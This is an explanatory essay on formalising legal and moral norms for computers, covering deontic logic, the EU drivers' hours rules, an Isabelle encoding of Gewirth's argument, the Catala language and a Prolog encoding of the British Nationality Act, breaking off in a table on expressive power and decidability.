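# Formalising moral and legal reasoning for machines: what is gained and what is left out

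## What it means to put a norm into a formal language

Formalisation means restating a norm or an argument in a language with fixed symbols and rules of inference. A norm here is any statement of what someone must, must not or may do, such as a speed limit, a rule about who qualifies for a benefit, or the moral principle that one should keep promises. Philosophers formalise norms to find out what follows from them. Governments and software firms do it because a computer cannot apply a rule until someone has written it in a form the computer can process. An encoding is the formal version of a particular norm, and the coder is whoever writes it, whether a lawyer or a programmer.

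Restating a norm in a formal language makes it precise enough to calculate with. It also leaves things out because the language has no symbol for them, the coder omitted them, or nobody collects the data.

### Symbols, inferences and models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes a logic as a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both. A formal language consists of an alphabet and rules that determine which strings of symbols are formulas. In propositional logic, the simplest case, capital letters stand for whole sentences and a few connectives join them: ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then".

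Brackets in a formal language show how the parts of a sentence group together, which English can leave unclear. The encyclopedia's example, "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", has two readings. In symbols the writer has to choose either (A ∧ (B ∨ C)) or ((A ∧ B) ∨ C), and logicians can prove that each formula has exactly one reading. If a benefit were available to anyone who "is resident, and has a low income, or has a disability", a disabled non-resident would qualify only on the second reading.

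A rule of inference allows a person or a program to write down a new formula, given formulas of a certain shape. The best known is modus ponens, which lets one infer B from A → B and A. A computer can apply the rule because this requires only matching patterns, not understanding what A and B mean.

The sentences of a formal language get their meaning from its formal semantics, the rules that fix when a sentence is true in an idealised model. In propositional logic, a model only assigns each letter the value 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the rules determine the value of every longer sentence. A ∧ B gets 1 when both parts have 1. A → B gets 0 only when A has 1 and B has 0. An argument is valid if no model makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. For classical logic, logicians have proved that the standard rules of inference yield all the valid arguments and no others.

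### A speed limit in symbols

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to mathematical logic for lawyers, take a rule that sets a maximum speed of 35 kilometres per hour for driving in an industrial area when it rains. They let P stand for "You drive in an industrial area", Q for "It rains" and R for "The driving speed is not more than 35 km/h". The rule becomes

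(P ∧ Q) → R

and the semantics gives it a value in every situation that P, Q and R can describe. Four of the eight are enough to see the pattern.

| Situation | P | Q | R | (P ∧ Q) → R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial area, rain, 30 km/h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Industrial area, rain, 50 km/h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Industrial area, dry, 50 km/h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elsewhere, rain, 50 km/h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

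Some results hold whatever the facts are. The formula ¬Q → ((P ∧ Q) → R) has the value 1 in all eight situations, which a program can confirm by checking each one. In English, it means that nobody can break this clause in dry weather.

The formula is true exactly when the driving is legal under the clause, so it serves as a test of compliance, which is what Joosten and Montoya García want from it. But it leaves out the word "allowed", which was in the original rule. R describes how fast the car is going, not how fast it may go. If a programmer stored the formula as a true premise and then entered P and Q, the program would derive R by modus ponens, reaching the false conclusion that a car doing 90 in the rain is doing 35 or less. Expressing the duty itself requires a further symbol, such as O for "it is obligatory that", with its own rules. Logics with such symbols are called deontic.

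Joosten and Montoya García argue that mathematical rigour holds only between the formula and its semantics. The value of P might come from a GPS position and the value of R from a speedometer, while Q depends on somebody's judgement about whether drizzle counts as rain. The semantics takes these values as given. They also compare speed, which an instrument can measure, with driving, which is harder to define. A driver stopped at a red light is still driving, but a driver asleep in a parked car with the engine on for the air conditioning is not, although both have speed zero. Deciding which measurement stands for which word is a modelling choice that rests on trust and common sense. A proof that a program computes (P ∧ Q) → R correctly therefore doesn't show that Q had the right value in a particular case. Even the exact part can contain errors, since people make mistakes in proofs and the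 programs that check proofs can have bugs.

### From ordinary speech to Pq

Hansson (2001), in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, holds that formalisation in philosophy typically takes two steps, first from common language to a regimented philosophical language and then from that language to symbols. He calls each step an idealisation, meaning a deliberate simplification for the sake of clarity, so a norm has usually changed before anyone writes it in symbols.

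Hansson gives a worked example in *La formalización en la filosofía* (2007), the Spanish translation of an essay from 2000. It begins with the ordinary sentence "Roberta is permitted to enter the building." In everyday use, this implies that she may also stay outside, so it would sound odd to a firefighter whose job obliges her to go in. The regimented version is "It is permitted that Roberta enters the building", where "permitted" is a technical term that applies to a state of affairs rather than to something Roberta does. It no longer implies that she may stay outside, so in this sense Roberta has permission to enter even if she must enter.

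Philosophers prefer this one-sided sense because they can build the two-sided one out of it. If P is one-sided permission and q is "Roberta enters the building", then Pq ∧ P¬q gives the everyday meaning that she may enter and she may stay out. They can't do the reverse, because two-sided permission is missing both when Roberta must enter and when she must not, so its absence alone doesn't distinguish a duty from a ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists "permissible" and "optional" as separate notions, and "optional" is closer to what a doorman would mean. A coder who translates "may" in a statute as P has chosen the one-sided sense, perhaps without noticing.

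Translating the regimented sentence into symbols gives Pq, which omits the sentence's inner structure. The letter q is an atom, the smallest unit that the encoding treats as simply true or false, and it has no separate symbols for Roberta or the building. A program that stores Pq therefore cannot connect it with a general rule about visitors or buildings. Richer languages, with letters for individuals and relations, restore that structure but are more complicated to work with.

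Hansson thinks most of the idealisation usually happens in the first step. He argues that the technical "permitted" is already closer to P than to the everyday word in most of the ways that matter philosophically. Moral philosophers who use no symbols idealise in a similar way when they treat "John ought to", "It is a duty for John to" and "John has an obligation to" as synonyms, although ordinary speakers would sometimes accept one and reject another. If he is right, people are often wrong to blame the symbols for what a formal theory of ethics leaves out.

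Nobody has measured this, and "most" is a judgement about which differences count. The claim is persuasive for "permitted". It needs adjusting for legal texts, because legal language already differs from ordinary speech. In a footnote, Hansson credits the logician David Makinson with observing that formal accounts of legal relations take three steps, from ordinary language to legal discourse, then to the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's typology of legal relations, and then to symbols. The claim needs a larger adjustment for machines. A philosopher who has written Pq can still reread the prose, but a program has only Pq and whatever else the coder typed in, so a loss in the last step does more harm in a program than in a journal article.

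A separate difficulty is that formal semantics treats sentences as true or false, and it is doubtful whether "Jane ought to help her brother" is either. Hansson therefore lets the formula represent a related sentence, that some valid norm requires Jane to help her brother, where validity is relative to a given code. That sentence can be true or false. This approach suits law fairly well because there is usually a text to cite, but in ethics somebody has to choose the code first.

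### Taking the context out

Neither Pq nor the English sentence behind it specifies which building Roberta may enter, or on what day. People fill this in from the situation. *Formality* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1995), on the Principia Cybernetica Web, defines an expression as formal to the extent that it is precise and its meaning stays the same when the context changes. The meaning of "I'll see him tomorrow" depends on who says it and when, whereas "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13 1992" normally refers to the same event whoever says it. By this definition, ordinary prose is formal to some degree. *Variation in the contextuality of language* proposes a formality score that rises with the use of nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions and falls with the use of pronouns, adverbs, verbs and interjections.

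Any driver reading the speed limit understands "it rains" as raining here and now. The letter Q specifies neither place nor time, so the coder has to supply both and decide whether a shower that stopped two minutes ago still counts.

The process has no natural end. Heylighen and Dewaele point out that a definition fixes the meaning of a term with other terms, which need definitions in turn, so some appeal to shared background always remains. They also invoke Gödel's theorem and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but these are about provability and physical measurement and add little to the argument about definitions.

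### Close to the original, and useful

An encoding of a norm should be both faithful and useful, and these aims conflict. If it strays too far from the original, it encodes a different norm. But an exact copy of an unclear norm is just as unclear, so an encoding usually has to differ from the original to be useful, for instance by settling an ambiguity or exposing a consequence that the wording hid.

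In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that when an exact concept replaces a vague one, usefulness matters more than closeness to the ordinary meaning. He was content for zoologists to replace the everyday concept of a fish with a technical one that covered different animals, because the new concept supported more general laws. Hansson thinks philosophers have less room than scientists to depart from ordinary meaning. Physicists can justify their concept of heat by experiment, whatever people ordinarily mean by warm and cold. But a philosopher's concept of permission is justified only if it clarifies the ordinary one, so a theory that moves too far from ordinary meaning loses its purpose.

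Hansson still accepts some odd results to keep the system simple. Most logics let users swap logically equivalent expressions, so "John ought not to kill his wife's murderer" implies that John ought either to kill only other people or to kill nobody. The inference seems to permit murder, but Hansson would keep the system and bear this flaw in mind, because a logic without such swaps is much weaker. Others reject this trade-off. Hansson cites Nicholas Rescher, who held that an acceptable formal analysis must ultimately agree fully with ordinary conceptions, and Hector-Neri Castañeda, who allowed simplicity to count only when choosing between theories that account for exactly the same data.

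Hansson's tolerance seems reasonable for a theory in a book, but the stricter view is more persuasive when the formula will determine someone's fine. A coder has no authority to amend the speed limit, unlike the zoologists, who were free to redefine their own terms. Hansson also regards different formalisations of one concept as complements, each bringing out a different aspect. That works well in academic discussion, but an agency whose two encodings disagree still has to choose one result to send the driver.

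### How the field developed

Ernst Mally presented the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. It implied that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case, so every speeding driver would have a duty to speed. Almost all later deontic logicians have found this equivalence unacceptable (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari 2026, *Mally's Deontic Logic*). Active research began with Georg Henrik von Wright's system of 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. In his system, letters stood for types of act, such as attending. Other logicians soon used the letters for whole propositions, and von Wright followed them (McNamara 2010, *Supplement to Deontic Logic*). Deontic logicians had thus made the move that Hansson describes for Roberta, from something a person does to a state of affairs.

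In the 1980s researchers began to write statutes as logic programs, sets of if-then rules from which a machine can derive answers. In the best-known example, published in 1986, a group at Imperial College London encoded a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981. Machine ethics, which tries to build systems that apply moral principles to their own choices, took shape as a field in the 2000s. Rules as code, the practice of publishing or drafting legislation in a form that computers can execute, dates from about 2018, when a New Zealand government team experimented with writing policy, law and software together.

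In all of these projects a norm passes through roughly the same stages. Someone first chooses a formal language, which determines what the encoding can express. The speed limit, for example, could be written in propositional logic with or without the operator O. Someone then translates the text, deciding that P stands for "industrial area" and Q for "it rains". Next, the facts have to be supplied, by a GPS receiver for P and perhaps by a weather station several kilometres away for Q. Finally, an official or a program decides whether a 0 in the final column leads to a fine, a warning or nothing.

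## Errors and hidden assumptions that formalisation brings to light

A coder has to settle in advance many questions about a rule that its readers can leave open until they have to decide a case, because a program needs an instruction for every case it may have to handle. Much of the gain from formalising a norm comes from having to settle these questions. Doing so has helped people find faults in a European traffic law, a well-known moral argument and an official benefits calculator.

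### What symbols add to careful prose

Hansson thinks the greatest benefit of formalising is that it isolates the important parts of a problem, which careful prose also does. He adds four more specific benefits, which symbols tend to provide better than prose does.

Formalisation can show that some of a theory's basic concepts are definable in terms of others. "Ought", "may" and "forbidden", for example, can all be expressed with a single operator. If O stands for obligation, O¬ means "it is forbidden that" and ¬O¬ expresses one-sided permission. It is less clear how to define "good" in terms of "better". Some philosophers have defined a good state of affairs as one that is better than its negation, others as one that is better than some indifferent state of affairs. Formal work showed that these similar-sounding definitions agree only under rather special conditions. For instance, if none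 of the things being compared is indifferent, nothing is good by the second definition, although plenty may be good by the first.

Formalising also makes people state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. Anyone who calls one option better than another assumes some set of options. A formal model of preference has to specify that set, including whether the options exclude one another. Suppose a court must choose whatever is best for a child. She can both live with her mother and see her father at weekends, so it makes little sense to rank these two options until someone has combined them into complete arrangements.

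Symbols can support arguments that are too subtle to keep coherent in ordinary prose. Hansson gives the example of Alfred Tarski's analysis of truth. A moral example is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The argument moves between what an agent values, what the agent needs and what other people ought to do, and in prose it is hard to tell whether words such as "necessary" keep the same meaning throughout.

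The last benefit is a pressure towards completeness. Hansson means the search for a full list of valid inferences, and the equivalent for a statute is a full list of situations. The European Union's rules on lorry drivers' hours limit "daily driving time", roughly the driving between one daily rest and the next rest. Joosten and Montoya García point out that a driver on the first day of the job has no earlier rest on record, so on a literal reading there is no daily driving time to limit. A human reader would hardly notice the problem, but the programmer has to decide what the software should do.

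Hansson makes only modest claims for these benefits, because philosophers have no measurements against which to test a formal theory. People who encode statutes are slightly better off, because they can run an encoding on particular cases and ask whether anyone would accept the results.

### Lorry drivers' hours

Regulation 561/2006 sets the rules on drivers' hours. A tachograph in the vehicle records what the driver is doing, and software checks this log against the regulation. In *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, Müller and Joosten (2023) encoded the rules for a single driver article by article. They represent a log as a string with one letter for each minute: d for driving, r for resting and w for other work. Two months make a string of 87,840 letters, which is too long to check by eye.

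The encoding is a stopwatch automaton, an idealised machine that moves between states such as "drive", "break" and "regular daily rest" while stopwatches run. Under Article 7, for example, a driver must take a 45-minute break after driving for four and a half hours. One stopwatch runs only in the "drive" state. The automaton can leave that state only if this stopwatch shows four and a half hours or less, and a 45-minute break resets the stopwatch to zero. A log is legal if the automaton can read it to the end without getting stuck.

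Writing the rules in this form showed that some cases have no determinate answer. Under Article 6.1, drivers may drive for nine hours a day, or for up to ten hours "not more than twice during the week". The regulation defines a week as running from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday, but a driving day runs from one rest to the next, so it can include parts of both Sunday and Monday. A driver who has already driven two ten-hour days this week might set out again on Sunday evening and finish on Monday after another ten hours at the wheel. The regulation has no rule for deciding which week this driving belongs to, so it could be the third long day of the old week, which is illegal, or the first of the new week, which is legal.

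Müller and Joosten's automaton assigns the driving to the new week. Its counter for long days resets to zero when the week changes and goes up by one when the driver starts the rest that follows a long day, which here is on Monday. Other tachograph programs handle this differently. One of them, Police Controller, lets the user fix the allocation or have the software pick the one that gives the smallest fine. Two inspectors could therefore apply the same law to the same log and reach different results.

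In other cases the answer is clear but hard to accept. Joosten and Montoya García describe a driver who drives for one minute, stops for two, drives for another minute, and repeats this 135 times. The total driving time is 135 × 2 = 270 minutes, exactly four and a half hours, so the driver has complied with Article 7. But the whole exercise lasts 135 × 4 = 540 minutes, or nine hours, without a proper break. The two-minute stops are too short to count as the required break, but they don't count as driving either. It makes no difference if the tachograph logs them as other work, since the limit applies only to driving. (A stop of a single minute would count as driving under a separate rule on how tachographs round.)

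Joosten and Montoya García doubt that anyone meant to allow this, because the driver would be exhausted by the end. They admit the pattern is artificial, and Müller and Joosten expect such cases to be generally easy to construct. The example is therefore little evidence of danger on real roads, but it does show that the rule limits minutes of driving, when its purpose was presumably to limit fatigue.

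### A debt of one hour

The most surprising result concerns weekly rest. In any two consecutive weeks, a driver must take either two regular rests of at least 45 hours each, or one regular rest and one reduced rest of at least 24 hours. A driver who takes a reduced rest must make up the missing hours in one block before the end of the third week after it.

Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, consider a driver who rests for 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours in six successive weeks. The first rest is an hour short, so the driver must make up that hour by the end of week 4. But taking the hour from the 45-hour rest in week 2, 3 or 4 leaves only 44 hours for that week, which makes it a reduced rest that must also be made up.

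| Week in which the driver repays the hour | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Weeks 1 and 2 are both reduced, which is illegal |
| 3 | Week 3 is now reduced and owes an hour by the end of week 6. Weeks 4 and 6 can't repay it, because each is next to the reduced week 5, and week 5 is already at the 24-hour minimum |
| 4 | Weeks 4 and 5 are both reduced, which is illegal |

Every option fails, so the six weeks together are illegal. But the last five are legal on their own, because the driver still has time to make up the 21 hours missing from week 5. The first five are also legal on their own, because a longer rest in week 6 could make up the missing rest.

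The two ends of the example can be any number of weeks apart, because adding 45-hour weeks in the middle lets the driver keep passing the debt forward two or three weeks at a time. But the driver can't carry the debt past the 24-hour week if the following week has only 45 hours of rest. Whether this week's record is legal can therefore depend on a single hour of rest long ago, a property that Jespersen and colleagues call non-locality. They also found it in the rule for rests that straddle two weeks. In discussing that rule, they note that nobody has to keep tachograph records for more than a year, so the evidence of a violation may be gone before anyone discovers it.

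Formalisation was more useful here than for the Sunday problem, which an attentive lawyer could have found by reading. Each sentence of the compensation rule is simple, and the problem appears only when someone tracks the debt over many weeks. Jespersen and colleagues only sketch their proof, but they report that similar results have been checked with Coq, a theorem prover, which is a program that searches for or checks proofs in a formal language.

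They also noticed a simpler oversight in the same rule, which sets a deadline for making up the missing hours but no earliest date. Read literally, the rule would let a driver count extra rest taken three years before.

### The missing premises in a moral argument

Theorem provers can find gaps in moral arguments too. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of contradiction, that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency, and he claimed to derive it without assuming any moral principle at the start. In outline, the argument runs:

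1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods, at least for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

The largest jump is from 4 to 5, since it goes from what I need and value to what other people owe me.

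Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle, a theorem prover for higher-order logic. Higher-order logic has variables for individuals, properties and whole propositions, so it can express a phrase like "any purpose whatsoever". They used it to define two further logics, following a method that Benzmüller and others have also developed into a framework called LogiKEy. One is a deontic logic with conditional obligations, written O⟨φ|σ⟩ and read as "φ ought to be the case, given σ". The other deals with words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. It evaluates each sentence relative to a context, which consists of an agent and a possible world (one complete way things could be).

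The encoding also needs a definition of a right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a person's right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with that person's having it. In symbols, with a for the person and φ for the thing in question:

RightTo(a, φ) ≡ O(∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, φ(a)))

where ∀b means "for every individual b".

Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to prove the conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that they had to add or amend three:

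- **Goodness:** if something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that an agent necessarily regards it as good.
- **Ought implies ought to can:** if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. The more familiar principle, "ought implies can", already followed from the deontic logic but was too weak for the proof.
- **Interference:** someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.

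These fill the gap between steps 4 and 5. My freedom and well-being are a necessary good for me, so by the premise about goodness I ought to have them. The amended principle then implies that it ought to be possible for me to have them. By the premise about interference, this is equivalent to nobody being permitted to interfere with them, which is what the definition of a right requires. The proof assumes nothing about me except that I act for a purpose, so it holds for every agent, which gives step 6.

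Isabelle can verify the proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program, Nitpick, found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the premises are true. The premises are therefore consistent, which matters because anything can be proved from contradictory premises.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they repaired as minor, and they don't defend Gewirth's theory itself. They argue that their amended version of "ought implies can" is closer to what Gewirth wrote than the usual version is. But a sceptic would hardly consider the premise about goodness minor, because it turns what agents value into what ought to be so, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish. The premise about interference is also odd. It works in both directions, so if an illness makes someone's well-being impossible, it follows that somebody is interfering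 with it. Anyone who rejects either premise can reject the proof, even though Isabelle has checked it. The encoding still helps such critics by letting them point to the exact line that seems wrong.

### A fault in French benefit software

Statutes usually state a general rule and qualify it later. Under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. A later paragraph substitutes $500,000 for certain married couples, and another removes the exclusion for anyone who has used it in the past two years. The general rule is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. Programmers tend to put the special cases first, so their code soon stops resembling the statute.

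*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps the order of the statute. Programmers write each piece of code beside the legal paragraph it encodes and can mark it as an exception to an earlier rule. Lawyers sit with them and check the code against the statute.

To test the language, they encoded the French family benefits, which depend on the number and age of a household's children, its income and where it lives. The rules are set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

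Merigoux and colleagues then ran some test cases through their program and the official online simulator, and the results agreed. They couldn't compare cases of children in the care of social services, because the simulator didn't cover them. But its source code was public, as part of a project called OpenFisca, and when they read it closely they found that its programmers had missed an exception. Under article L755-12, the income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The programmers corrected the code after the researchers reported the error.

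People found this fault by comparing two programs line by line, after automatic tests had shown no difference. No proof had revealed it either. Catala helped because the Catala team had gone through every article and written down each exception next to its source. A careful team using another language might have caught the same error, and with only one such comparison it is hard to say how much Catala contributed.

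Catala itself contained a hidden choice about how to round dates. There is no 31 February, so software that adds one month to 31 January has to round to the end of February or the beginning of March, and a person's entitlement may depend on which it uses. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, describe problems with the ready-made date software that Catala had been using. They replaced it, let coders specify the rounding where the law or an accepted interpretation fixes it, and added a check that tries to prove that a result does not depend on the rounding. *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to Catala programs. This technique generates test cases automatically by working out which inputs would make a program follow a path that earlier tests did not cover, so it could help with rare combinations like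 a single child in an overseas territory.

### Gaps that still need a decision

A coder who finds a gap in a law has to fill it, and different coders may fill it differently. Under Article 8.2 of the drivers' regulation, a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours of the end of the previous one. Jespersen and colleagues argue that, read literally, this requires the rest to have both begun and ended within the 24 hours. Drivers could then never extend a daily rest into a weekly one, which lasts longer than 24 hours, although the regulation expressly allows this. They suggest that the drafters meant only that the rest must have begun. On that reading, a rest that starts in the twentieth hour is in time, but it is too late in Müller and Joosten's automaton, where an eleven-hour rest has to start within the first thirteen hours. Joosten worked on both papers, so even closely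 connected experts can interpret the same wording differently.

Jespersen and colleagues object that programmers, rather than legislators, end up deciding what is legal. As a radical remedy, they discuss making the algorithm itself the law. Programmers could then no longer mistranslate the law, and the Sunday problem would disappear, because the official program would assign the driving to one week or the other. But the drafters could still enact a rule with consequences they had not foreseen. Joosten and Montoya García observe that some of the faults they describe could have gone unnoticed even if the legislators had written the law in code. The nine hours of stopping and starting would be legal under an official program that simply added up the minutes of driving, and someone would still have to think of the case and decide that the result was unacceptable.

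Proofs have a similar limit, since they show only that a conclusion follows from the encoded premises. Merigoux and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify the main steps in translating Catala code into an ordinary program. This guards against errors in those steps, but if the coder has misread the statute, the program will reproduce the misreading.

Only a person who knows the law can catch that kind of mistake, and a small study by the same team suggests that this isn't easy. They showed 18 French law students with no programming experience a Catala encoding of part of section 121 in which they had deliberately changed a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to". After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven had spotted the reversed sign. Merigoux and colleagues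 found this very encouraging after a two-hour session on an unfamiliar foreign tax law. The study was too informal to support firm conclusions, but five of the seven were ready to certify code that contained an error, and a verified compiler would have preserved that error in the finished program.

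## What a machine can compute from formal norms, and at what cost

A machine can use an encoding of the norms and the facts of a case to derive the legal result and list the rules it used. It can also check whether a set of norms is consistent, or search for cases in which two encodings disagree. Some of these tasks take a fraction of a second and others are impossible, depending largely on how much the formal language can express.

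### Citizenship by birth

The Imperial College encoding of the British Nationality Act shows how a program reaches a legal result. Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) say the full encoding has about 500 rules. They wrote it for Prolog, a logic programming language.

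Section 1(1) of the Act gives citizenship to people born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983 if either parent was then a British citizen or "settled" in the country, which roughly means living there with no time limit on their stay. A simplified version of the encoding looks like this, where the capital letters are variables:

1. X becomes a citizen on date D if X was born in the UK on D, D is 1 January 1983 or later, and X has a qualifying parent on D.
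2. X has a qualifying parent on D if Z is a parent of X and Z is a citizen on D.
3. X has a qualifying parent on D if Z is a parent of X and Z is settled in the UK on D.
4. Z is a parent of X if Z is X's mother (with a matching rule for fathers).
5. X is a citizen on date E if X became a citizen on or before E, X is alive on E, and X has not lost citizenship in the meantime.

Suppose that Leila, an invented person, was born in Leeds on 12 March 1985. Her mother, Samira, was settled in the UK but not a citizen, and no father is on record. An official wants to know whether Leila was a citizen on 1 June 2005. Prolog works backwards from the question:

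- By rule 5, Leila was a citizen on that date if she had already become one, was alive and had not lost her citizenship.
- By rule 1, she became a citizen at birth if she was born in the UK, on or after 1 January 1983, to a qualifying parent. The facts settle the place and the date, which leaves the parent.
- Rule 4 identifies Samira as a parent. Rule 2 fails because Samira was not a citizen, so Prolog goes back and tries rule 3, which succeeds because she was settled.
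- Leila was alive in 2005, and the program finds no sign that she had renounced her citizenship or that the government had taken it away. Rule 5 therefore gives the answer yes.

When the program needs a fact it doesn't have, it displays a question for the user. If the user types "why", it prints the chain of rules that made the question relevant. After the program displays its answer, the user can type "how" to see the last rule used and the conditions that were met, and can then examine each condition in the same way. For Leila, the explanation would be based on her birth in the UK after the Act came into force and her mother's settled status. Someone who thinks the answer is wrong can therefore find the rule or fact to challenge.

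People still have to decide some questions. The Act requires some applicants to be "of good character" but doesn't define the phrase. The simplest treatment is to give a qualified answer, such as "this person is a citizen if he is of good character". Where the Secretary of State has discretion, Sergot and colleagues added a separate rule that applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should.

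### When the papers are missing

The last condition of rule 5 contains a "not". It would be hard to prove that Leila had never lost her citizenship, so the program tries to prove that she had, and treats that claim as false if every attempt fails. This method, called negation as failure, is safe only under a closed-world assumption, meaning that the program has or can obtain every relevant truth. It works well for exceptions, because it would be odd to make everyone prove that no exception applies to them.

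But suppose Samira's immigration papers have been lost. Rule 3 now fails, and the program outputs that Leila is not a citizen. The output would be the same if Samira had been a tourist, so the official can't tell whether there is evidence against Leila or just no evidence. If another rule denies passports to non-citizens, Leila will be refused one because Samira's papers are missing. Displaying a question to the user doesn't fully solve this, since an official who finds no record may type "no".

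Sergot and colleagues found a case in which the method reversed the law. Section 1(2) covers newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. Unless someone shows the contrary, the law treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent. In their first encoding, the baby was a citizen if the program could not show that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. Suppose negation as failure handles both negatives and nobody knows who the parents are. The program can't show that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It counts this as showing the contrary and denies citizenship to a baby the section was meant to protect.

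Their remedy was to let the user enter negative facts directly, for example that the mother was not settled, and to display these questions only after someone had identified both parents. They did not find this entirely satisfactory. They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that the child was a citizen, and they found no provision for this in the Act.

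Robert Kowalski, a member of the team, later suggested a more general safeguard in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He proposes using negation as failure only for concepts that someone has explicitly declared complete. Section 37(4) of the Act is such a declaration, since it rules out any way of becoming a Commonwealth citizen or British subject other than under the Act. A coder could perhaps make a similar declaration about the government's own register of people who have renounced citizenship, but hardly about forty-year-old immigration papers.

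The choice of negation is also a legal choice, because it determines who loses when evidence is missing. Section 1(2) puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes the baby's citizenship, but negation as failure puts it on whoever needs the missing fact, unless the coder notices and arranges the rules differently.

### Checking norms before anyone applies them

A machine can also examine the rules themselves. For example, a program can search for a case in which the two encodings of the ambiguous benefit rule about residence, low income and disability give different results. It would find the disabled non-resident, and the drafting team could then decide whether it meant to include that person. Three true-or-false conditions produce eight situations to check, but 40 produce about a trillion, so larger comparisons need better methods than checking every one.

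*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) explains how the LogiKEy framework checks moral and legal theories. Its theorem provers can show that norms contradict each other, and its model finders look for a situation in which all the norms hold together or for a counterexample to a claimed conclusion.

One of their tests combines European data protection law with a contract:

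- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- Under the contract, it must keep data that it has processed lawfully.
- It has processed some of a customer's data unlawfully.

A lawyer would see no contradiction here. Yet when Benzmüller and colleagues encoded these statements in standard deontic logic, the model finder found no situation in which they all held. A prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. It also derived a duty to kill someone called Mary, because everything follows from a contradiction. The problem disappeared when they used a different logic, in which obligations depend on circumstances. So the fault lay in the first logic, which is known to have trouble with duties that arise from breaking other duties. When a consistency check fails, someone still has to work out whether to change the norms or the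 logic.

Benzmüller and colleagues envisage a similar check on each important action in a finished system. One component, which could be a neural network, proposes an action. An ethical reasoner compares it with the encoded norms and the available facts, then returns a verdict and an explanation. The system carries out only actions that pass. For instance, if a smart home's software proposed sending a recording of a resident to a neighbour, the reasoner could block it for lack of consent. The first component can be opaque because the check applies to what it proposes. But the check depends on the information about the proposal. If the description of the recording omits the resident, the reasoner cannot detect a breach of the privacy rule.

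### Proving that a system follows its policy

Checking each action as it comes up does not show that the checker itself works. Formal verification tries to prove this in advance for everything the program could do. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the verification of Ethan, a system for making ethical decisions in exceptional circumstances, using examples from unmanned aircraft.

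When something goes wrong, a planner gives Ethan several candidate plans, each with a list of the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or one of the Rules of the Air. An ethical policy for the situation ranks these violations, and Ethan picks the plan whose violations are least serious. For example, a sensible policy would rank breaking a rule about which way to turn as less serious than landing among walkers.

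The researchers then applied model checking, which explores every state that a program can reach. They proved, among other properties, that Ethan picks a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse according to the policy someone has given it.

The proof covers only the choice among the plans and assumes the rest of the system works correctly. Ethan receives the lists of violations as input, so if the planner fails to account for the walkers, the aircraft may land on them and the proof will still hold. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the planner has found a good option. Dennis and Fisher note that the project assumed normal operation to be ethical by default, on the basis that testing or verification elsewhere would ensure it.

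Other systems are like Ethan in this respect. Dennis and Fisher found that, in the case studies, such systems either assessed the situation in very simple ways or were given the information in a suitable form. The creators of an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoes strikes that break the laws of war, openly assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, which may well be the hardest part in a real battle.

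### The price of expressive power

A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer, and tractable if the procedure needs no more time and memory than people have in practice. The more a formal language can express, the less likely questions posed in it are to be decidable or tractable.

| Language | Example of what it can express | Is it decidable whether a conclusion follows? | Cost |
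|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | If Leila was born here and Samira was settled, Leila is a citizen | Yes | Often fast, but all known methods can take exponential time on the worst cases |
| Datalog | Anyone born here to a settled parent is a citizen | Yes | For a fixed set of rules, manageable growth (polynomial) as the data increase |
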